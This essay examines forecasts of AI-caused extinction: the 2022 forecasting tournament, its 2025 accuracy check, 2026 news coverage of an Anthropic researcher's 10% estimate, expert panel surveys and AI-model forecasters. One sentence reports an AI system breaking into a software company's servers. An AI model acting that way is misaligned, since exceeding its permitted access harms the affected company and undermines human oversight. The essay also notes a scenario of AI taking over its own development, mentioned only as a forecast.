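Narayanan and Kapoor indicate their own view in an example about Lina Khan, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan had called herself an optimist and put her p(doom) at about 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which would put a real optimist's estimate near 0.015%. The superforecasters' median is 25 times that figure.

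### Deciding without a number

The main reply is that decision-makers rely on some estimate whether or not they write it down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without anyone saying how large. He compared FRI's work to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy took the tournament's figures for the danger of engineered pandemics as the "gold standard", while warning that they were not necessarily correct. Without them he would have had to use someone else's guess or his own.

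Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Hickman imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which the person gives a 1% chance of happening. Those figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. The error is a little embarrassing in a defence of forecasting, and it supports the view that even professionals handle tiny probabilities badly. But nobody could have caught it if the person had said "negligible", the sort of word Hickman complains about.

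Disagreement over a probability also doesn't make it small. Someone who has no idea whether the superforecasters or the experts are right, and gives each an even chance, would put the risk at about 1.7%. Someone who thinks the superforecasters are nine times as likely to be right would still put it at about 0.64%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that averaging two guesses produces a third guess. That is fair, but the uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero.

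Both medians may also be high enough to justify action. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would support drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, which is why they think the probability needs a proper basis.

Another reader of the essay raised a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve. A government that wants to deflect asteroids can compare the risk with and without its programme. With AI, it is unclear what doing nothing would mean, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them. Policymakers need to know how much a particular rule would change the risk, and they can't learn that from an estimate of either 0.38% or 3%.

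The two sides are closer on policy than their arguments suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Karger suspects that superforecasters and experts might agree on measures such as making AI companies liable for harm, and wonders whether researchers should spend less effort on the probabilities and more on finding such agreement. He also concedes that a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online and would find an analyst's account of the mechanisms easier to use. The first reader's comment applies here too, since a policy chosen because it helps when the risk is negligible should also be good enough if the risk is high.

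### Podcasts on both sides

The essay's argument soon reached podcast listeners. Tech Policy Podcast interviewed Kapoor for an episode named after his and Narayanan's book, *AI Snake Oil*, and listed "p(doom): your guess is as good as anyone's" among the topics. That is close to the essay's claim that forecasters' hunches about AI extinction are no more credible than other people's. The episode summary goes further, referring to the "incoherence" of precise predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that the estimates lacked evidence, which does not make them incoherent. They had also said that they largely agreed with Scott Alexander's defence of giving probabilities to unique events.

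Doom Debates took the opposite view in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), released on 5 August, about a week after the essay. The presenter spent 52 minutes on the essay and wrote in the show notes that it contributed nothing except a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can apply to any event. This criticism mostly misses their argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept such probabilities in principle and ask what entitles a government to act on them.

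FRI's own researchers give the essay more support than that. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. They also found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern would fit a tendency to hold more extreme views when forecasts won't be tested soon, but it would also fit a danger that really is further off.

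Hickman thought the short-run questions could help people decide whose forecasts to trust. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, people should be slower to trust that person's view that the danger is hype. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting future milestones, but not at forecasting extinction. In September 2024, many of the tournament's short-run questions were about to resolve. Karger expected the results to be "muddled", with each group ahead on some questions and too little disagreement about the near future to show which group was right.

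## The first check of the forecasts against events, 2025

Karger had expected "muddled" results from the short-run questions, and he was mostly right. On 2 September 2025 FRI announced *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a study of the questions settled by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The results were clearer on the AI questions, where both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

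Earlier in 2025 the organisers had also published their journal paper on the tournament, with an explanation of the deadlock that reflects badly on the people most worried about AI. A writer who read only the accuracy study could report that events had already proved the calm forecasters wrong, while one who read only the journal paper on the same tournament could report that the alarmed forecasters believe what suits them.

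### Level scores

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that presumably counts the dates and parts of the 59 main questions separately. The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how much scores varied from person to person. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the median forecaster and one who beats 57% of the field, and a gap that small could easily be luck. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so a typical one would have ranked about 97th out of 100 in the tournament.

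FRI also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and it is hard to do better on these than by expecting more of the same. Equal scores on them are therefore weak evidence of who judges disasters well.

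Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This made the combined forecasts slightly more accurate than the no-change algorithm, but not more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3% are also medians, which counts a little in their favour. But a median only cancels errors when some forecasts are too high and others too low, and on AI most of the errors were in the same direction.

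### Four results in AI

The study's main evidence on AI comes from three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
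|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a very good forecaster sometimes gives a low probability to something that happens, but over several questions, some results should be better than expected and some worse. Here, all four were better than the forecasters had thought likely.

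A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose each percentage is the chance the group gave to a result at least as good as the real one. An unbiased forecaster's percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Four independent percentages would then average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries (their sum is 0.389, and the chance is 0.389⁴ ÷ 24), and 24.6% or less about once in 25. Under these assumptions, the superforecasters were almost certainly biased towards slow progress, and the experts probably were too.

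But the four questions were related. Progress in language models drove all of them, and two are about mathematics. If they amount to one surprise, the chances rise to about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts, neither of which is remarkable. The true chances are presumably somewhere between these and the figures for four independent questions, so the results provide little evidence for judging either group.

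Other forecasts suggest that the error was more than bad luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters and AI experts both badly underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts made in 2025, after the tournament, with the following 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

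It is less clear that forecasters underestimate everything about AI. Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus and found no bias when it pooled all the questions. Forecasts of benchmark scores had been too low, but forecasts of other kinds of AI progress had been too high. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on total economic output or employment by now. The evidence that superforecasters misjudge AI's test performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they misjudge its effects on the world, which are what extinction forecasts concern.

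### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

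The superforecasters had smaller errors on both. They seem to have expected slower technological change than the experts did in climate and AI alike, which helped their climate forecasts and hurt their AI forecasts. That may partly explain why the overall scores were level. It also makes a poor understanding of AI a less obvious explanation for the benchmark results, because a general expectation of slow change would have produced the same errors.

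### The journal paper's explanation

In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues try to explain why months of argument changed so little. They suggest that someone whose forecast will be checked next year has a good reason to look for evidence against it, because being wrong would be embarrassing. If the check comes in 2100, that reason mostly disappears, and people can go on collecting evidence for what they already think.

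Part of their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts, which would also make sense if the danger really is distant. The other part is that these believers overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. FRI could check this immediately, unlike the risk itself, because the tournament asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. People who overestimate how common their opinion is may have heard it mostly from friends and colleagues who share it.

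A kinder explanation is that a person who finds the case for danger overwhelming will naturally expect four months of debate to persuade others. That person has misjudged how persuadable people are, which is different from misjudging AI.

The theory also applies to both sides. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved quickly, and their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet either. Their bias would be harder to see, at least in percentage points, because a calm forecaster who gets carried away can only go from 0.38% to almost zero, a change of less than half a point, while a worried one can go from 3% to 30%.

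Karger and colleagues reported that the most worried participants made unexceptional short-range forecasts, and FRI found that accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk. In both studies, people's forecasts for the next few years had little to do with their beliefs about the end of the century. The paper therefore doesn't conflict with the accuracy study, and it doesn't support the story that worried people are biased and calm people are not.

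FRI sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. If the test included all 169 participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affected the accuracy scores, which were based on only 38 questions. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14, and FRI would probably miss it.

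### Vox returned to the story

The main news report on the accuracy study was Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), published three days after FRI's announcement. Matthews, who had covered the disagreement in 2023 and 2024, opens with two well-informed people who had changed their minds about when human-level AI would arrive. François Chollet, a researcher known for his skepticism of big claims about AI, now expected it sooner, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected it later because AI models still couldn't learn on the job as people do. Matthews presents the tournament as one of the most promising ways to settle such disputes.

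That opening presents the disagreement as something evidence might resolve, which is close to the *puzzle* reading. But the headline continues "They were all wrong", which gives a reader who stops there the *nobody knows* reading. That is also unfair to the experts, who had given the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance. Nobody would normally call that forecast a mistake. The experts' average probability was two and a half times the superforecasters', so a headline saying that superforecasters had missed the rise of AI would have been at least as accurate and would have left a very different impression.

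Few other outlets seem to have covered the study. The Ground News page *A Tournament Tried to Test How Well Experts Could Forecast AI Progress*, which groups reports of the same event, lists two articles with the same headline and opening, apparently the Vox story and a copy. Gizmodo mentioned the result on AI progress, but its article was mainly about what experts thought of the industry's claims of superintelligence. The Economist, Freethink and Luckbox had all reported the original gap, but a search found no story by any of them on the accuracy study. It also found no news coverage of the journal paper. A search can easily miss short items and articles behind paywalls, so this is weak evidence that none exist.

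Interest had fallen even among people who had argued about the tournament at length. On an effective altruism forum, the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the 2023 results scored 160 votes and its post on the 2024 follow-up study scored 196, but its post on the accuracy study scored only 41 and drew no comments. Votes on one forum are a crude measure of interest. But this was the first time anyone could compare a substantial number of the tournament's forecasts with events, and people who had read about the 0.38% estimate in 2023 may never have learned how the forecasters did.

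### From benchmarks to extinction

In 2023, some commentators suspected that superforecasters were mistaking real AI progress for hype, and the accuracy study gives that suspicion some support. But the superforecasters' errors about AI progress are far from enough to show that they are also wrong about extinction by the end of the century.

For AI to wipe out humanity, someone has to build a system capable of it, and the system then has to do it. Benchmarks are mainly evidence about the first step. After the tournament, FRI asked superforecasters to assume general AI by 2070, and they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Their estimate should therefore end up at roughly 1% if benchmark results fully convinced them that such systems were coming.

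The correction could be larger if AI came much earlier than 2070. General AI in 2030 would leave 70 years for something to go wrong before 2100, instead of 30. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200, 130 years after 2070, so a figure between 1% and 3% might be reasonable for 2100. By their own reasoning, superforecasters who now expect advanced AI much sooner should probably give a probability several times as high as before.

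That is far from showing that the experts were right. Their estimate also rose on that assumption, to 6%, so most of the disagreement would remain after the correction. Some sceptics also did not base their view on slow progress over the whole century. Those in FRI's follow-up study expected AI to outdo people at nearly all mental work by 2100, and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Refuting them would require showing that they are wrong about what such systems would do, which maths test scores cannot establish.

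Even a reader who rejected the superforecasters' estimate would be left with only the experts' 3%. Nothing in the accuracy study supports the concerned group's 20% in the follow-up, or Alexander's 33%.

Anyone who dismisses the superforecasters' view of extinction because they expected too little AI progress would also have to dismiss the warnings in AI 2027, whose forecasts were too fast. That widely read scenario, published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The experts expected too much of carbon capture, and by the same rule that would count against their judgment of other dramatic changes.

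A survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a better test. It had 421 respondents, mostly early in their careers and recruited through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They predicted most benchmarks well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of cybersecurity skills was 20 points too low, and they expected about half the revenue that three leading AI companies earned.

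The survey's respondents were forecasting one year ahead and had already seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT, while the tournament's participants had to look almost three years ahead from 2022. Comparing the two groups is therefore a poor test of whether worried people forecast better than calm ones. In the fairer comparison, within the survey, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Even people who agree on next year's test scores can disagree completely about what that progress will lead to.

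Some of the tournament's designers had anticipated this difficulty. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are "elusive". Four years later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still lists the use of track records on long-range questions as an open problem. The problem now applies to AI forecasters too. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success carries over to less traditional ones.

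The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, someone who had been undecided between the two groups should favour the experts by nine to one on this question, but if he doesn't, they should favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The answer will mostly reflect when advanced AI arrives, so the two groups could still disagree about whether it will cause human extinction.

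## Extinction estimates in the news of 2026

Few outlets covered the accuracy study in 2025. A year later, one man estimated the chance of extinction in a social media post, and his estimate spread through the news in two days.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed about the danger but stayed in his job. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote on X, adding that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

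According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X alone after about a day and a half. By Wednesday afternoon, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused the companies of racing blindly to build "a death machine", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Washington was already nervous because an AI system had broken into the servers of the software company Hugging Face.

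One reason Axios gives for taking insiders seriously is that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and with early data on future models months ahead. This access should help them predict what AI will be able to do next spring. It helps much less with predicting whether AI will have killed everyone by 2036, which also depends on governments, weapons and luck.

### How "the next decade" became 2030

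Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to September 2036, and the first reports gave this period correctly. On 9 September, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included "in the next 10 years" in its headline, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quoted a BBC report with the same date.

The wording became less precise the next day. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) had "within the next decade" in the text but "within the decade" under the headline, which could also mean by the end of the 2020s. Axios wrote that insiders were warning that AI could end humanity "this decade", though it later gave Hubinger's own figure with the correct date. The summary of Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), a Scripps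 News story of 17 September, also used "within the decade". By then the journalist Amanda Shendruk had quoted Hubinger's post accurately in her newsletter but, a few lines later, restated it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". On 21 September the same date appeared in an Irish Times headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

The mistake probably came from the phrase "within the decade", although some writers may have had Coxon or other insiders in mind. The mistake makes a large difference to the number. If the 10% were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. Hubinger's figure for 2030 is presumably lower, because he thought most of the danger was still to come. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported him as saying that current risks were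 low.

Maxwell also wrote that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger did not include that condition in the sentence where he gave the number. If he meant the number to be conditional, his overall estimate would be lower, since he presumably thinks there is some chance that the safeguards will be built.

### A number without a gap

In 2023 even the shortest news items about the tournament usually included two numbers, but many of the September 2026 stories included only one. The headline and opening of the Tom's Hardware story contain no estimate by forecasters. They do include a joke that Hubinger's figure is slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs, and his assurance that Anthropic is "trying its best". Brown's headline and summary in Scripps News attribute the warning to some researchers and people in the industry, and give no lower estimate. None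 of the three readings fits either piece, because readers can't interpret a disagreement if they hear only one side.

The Irish Times column of 21 September asks in its headline whether the writer should still invest in a pension. The line beneath it puts the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at almost 90% and advises readers to make the most of it. The quotation marks around "10% chance" hold the figure at arm's length, but neither the headline nor the line beneath it has another figure to set against it. (Even at 10%, nine readers in ten would still need the pension.)

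The same newspaper ran two other columns on the subject that week. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, presented predictions of doom as part of a hype cycle that helps the industry attract investment. He based this *overblown* reading on the motives of the people making the predictions, not on anyone's forecasting record. Three days later Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". These headlines and openings support his complaint.

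Some of the coverage involved little reporting. Newsradio 600 KOGO ran *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), an iHeart radio network story whose keywords include "ai-assisted". The headline writer used "soon" to mean ten years.

### Shendruk's and Harford's columns

Two writers did report other estimates alongside Hubinger's. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists the p(doom) of several well-known people, from Sam Altman's "more than 0%" to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95% or more. Yudkowsky has written a book arguing that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Shendruk calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, whom she quotes, she objects that nobody has any data on extinction by AI.

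Her piece includes lower estimates in a chart of the 2022 tournament's results, but the only median in her text is the highest, 4.75%, from specialists on extinction risk in general. The superforecasters' 0.38% appears only in the chart. This makes no difference to her, because she thinks combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That view is too sweeping, since medians beat typical single forecasts in the accuracy study on questions with known answers. Nobody knows whether this holds for extinction, but the forecasters in her chart had at least taken a test that Altman and Yudkowsky hadn't.

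Her main conclusion is the *nobody knows* reading. She also argues that talk of extinction benefits the industry by drawing attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as a fraud that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly a million dollars. Those harms are real, and a database she cites has recorded more than 1,600 incidents, but they don't show that the risk of extinction is small. If the probability is unknowable, it could as easily be higher than Hubinger's figure as lower.

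She also writes that nothing since 2022 has matched the tournament's scale. That is probably true of the time each person spent, but not of the number of experts, since FRI by then had a panel about three times as large.

The economist Tim Harford's column *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) is more useful for learning what forecasters think. His website dates it to 22 October, but he describes Hubinger's post as a couple of weeks old, so he presumably wrote it in September. He gives the deadline correctly. He quotes the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. He also reports forecasts that AI systems had made for FRI, which put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

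Harford introduces these low numbers with "for what it's worth", not as a refutation, and then asks what such predictions are for. People make them as small talk, to win attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help with a decision. Even an accurate forecast may not help. He recalls planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered that people would want it in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct probability of extinction wouldn't know from that alone which safeguards to require.

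His column is closest to *nobody knows*, in a milder form than Shendruk's. He leaves open the possibility that the danger is serious and doubts only that trading estimates is a good way to start discussing it. He doesn't mention the old gap between superforecasters and experts, or any figure from human forecasters.

### The panel of experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is a series of monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI announced it in November 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of about $1.07 million to FRI for an expert panel of this kind.

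The experts in LEAP are a broader group than the 30 or so in the tournament. LEAP's *AI for Science* (2025) reports that 277 of them answered one early survey, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between superforecasters' predictions and experts', but where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress.

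The survey that bears on Hubinger's claim ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined, as in the tournament, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives estimates for two possible worlds. In one, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The experts' estimates for 2030 are more than twelve times as high in the rapid world, and those for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high.

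Forecasters with high estimates and those with low ones agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the definition. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting before that happened.

FRI's summary doesn't give the superforecasters' estimate for this catastrophe separately, and that is the number most needed to tell whether the 2022 disagreement still exists. It does give both groups' estimates for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70% and the median expert at 62%, so the superforecasters were slightly more worried, though about an event that is nothing like extinction. The public's estimate was 35%.

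### The dashboard of AI forecasts

Harford's figures came from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which FRI launched on 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned. Its forecasters are AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that FRI takes the four models with the highest scores on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family, and reports the median of their answers. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says that each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits a probability with a short explanation, and that FRI repeats this every week.

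AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the immediate cause. The table lists AIRO's estimates alongside the others, but only Hubinger's figure is for extinction.

| Forecaster | Event | By 2030 | By September 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | – | Above 10% | – | – |
| LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% | – | 2% | 5% |
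| LEAP experts, slow progress | Same | 0.08% | – | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Same | 1% | – | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 10 September | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% | – | 6% | 12.3% |

Harford's "less than 5 per cent" for 2050 doesn't match AIRO's 6%. The dashboard changes weekly, so he may have seen a later number, but his figure for catastrophes from any cause, 8.5%, is the one from launch. Either AI's share had fallen or he made a mistake. The four models' estimates for 2050 also varied widely. Opus 5's was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%.

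Spreading the risk between 2030 and 2050 evenly gives rough values for the empty cells. LEAP's experts would then give about 0.8% by September 2036, or about 2% if progress is rapid, and AIRO's models would give about 2%. Hubinger's figure is then at least twelve times the experts' overall figure and about five times the models'. Killing everyone is also much harder than killing a tenth of humanity, and in 2022 the median estimates for extinction were a fifth to a quarter of those for catastrophe. If the same ratio held for LEAP's experts, they would put extinction by 2036 below 0.25%, and Hubinger's estimate would be more than forty times theirs.

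He may still be right, but a reporter who had looked for a second opinion in mid-September could have found a very different one.

### Who gives the high numbers now

In 2022, the high estimates came from people described as "AI experts" and the low ones from superforecasters. In the news of 2026, a large panel of experts gave low estimates, while the high ones came from individuals at AI companies. When FRI launched AIRO, it contrasted LEAP's 0.3% and 2% with the 25% chance of extinction "within the next few decades" that it attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

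Amodei was less specific than that. In the September 2025 remarks that FRI cites, he was asked about his p(doom) and gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The phrase covers extinction, but it could also cover a dictatorship built on AI or a war that most people survive, and it has no deadline. Shendruk's list has the same problem, because she defines p(doom) as the chance of extinction but lists Amodei at 10% to 25%. Part of the apparent gap between Amodei and the experts comes from comparing a vague bad outcome with a precisely defined one.

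The University of Queensland (2026) announced results from a different expert panel, which gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance each of causing catastrophe over the next five years if nobody acts to reduce them. With practical measures to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of experts at 272, about as many as LEAP has. Because "catastrophic" here begins at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, the results don't show that hundreds of experts agree with Hubinger, though a journalist could report them that way.

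AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% in 2022, and LEAP's experts put it at 5%. These were different people, so the lower figure also doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried. FRI's 2022 tournament relied on volunteers, many of them with ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's experts include economists and think-tank researchers who might well have given low answers in 2022 too. The tournament's participants argued for months before settling on a number, whereas LEAP's experts answer regular surveys. The period also differs, because an estimate "by 2030" covered eight years in 2022 and covers less than five now. Nobody seems to have put the 2026 questions to the 2022 experts, which would be the simplest way to find out whether they had changed their minds.

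Hubinger and Amodei do not represent everyone who builds AI. People who think the risk is negligible have little reason to post about it, and reporters have little reason to quote them if they do. LEAP's experts include dozens of people from industry, and FRI found no systematic differences in the first LEAP surveys between their forecasts and those of the economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. Those forecasts were about AI progress in general, so people in industry may still be more worried about catastrophe. Still, the new divide may be between people who volunteer an estimate in public and people who give one when surveyed.

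### AI systems as forecasters

AIRO deserves attention because some AI systems now forecast well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh the reasoning.

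Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8 on average. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. His examples fit a formula in which the score is 100 minus the typical error in percentage points, so both superforecasters and the best AI systems are typically about 31 points off.

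FRI had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, on different questions, and used statistics to adjust for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the 2024 superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although they do better in teams. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prediction-market prices FRI showed it, which suggests that the model copied them.

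A more recent comparison, a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, avoids the first problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the humans won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) thought that AI was now close to competing with the best people. He had doubted this a year earlier, though he had since begun working with an AI forecasting company. AI systems are now about as good as the best humans on ordinary questions.

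That is some reason to trust AIRO, and FRI claims only "some basis" for doing so. However, AIRO's four models are not the ones that topped ForecastBench. FRI picks them for general ability, and Harford reports that models without special tuning score only a little over 61, slightly below the average person. AIRO's models do their own research, which should help. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised ones.

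The models may not be independent of the human debate, either. A system that can search the web for the chance of an AI catastrophe will find the tournament, LEAP and Hubinger's post, which was in the news when FRI collected the launch forecasts on 10 September. AIRO's medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%, while the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The similarity may be coincidence, the models may have reached these numbers through similar arguments, or they may have drawn on the experts' published figures.

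The AI forecasts do not consistently support either side of the disagreement. Harford wrote that AI forecasters "do not foresee our imminent demise", which is true of their forecasts for 2030. For 2100, systems of a kind that now rivals superforecasters gave a figure nearly six times the superforecasters' earlier estimate and almost the same as the experts'. Both forecasts appeared on the same dashboard, so a journalist who quoted only the 2100 figure could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

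These systems also have trouble forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress. If AIRO's models make the same mistake about the coming decades, their estimates of catastrophe are probably too low, since LEAP's experts gave much higher estimates when FRI told them to assume rapid progress. AIRO tries to allow for this by asking the models for estimates that assume capabilities advance faster than expected over the next six months. This raises their estimate for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. But when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions like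 these than on ordinary ones.

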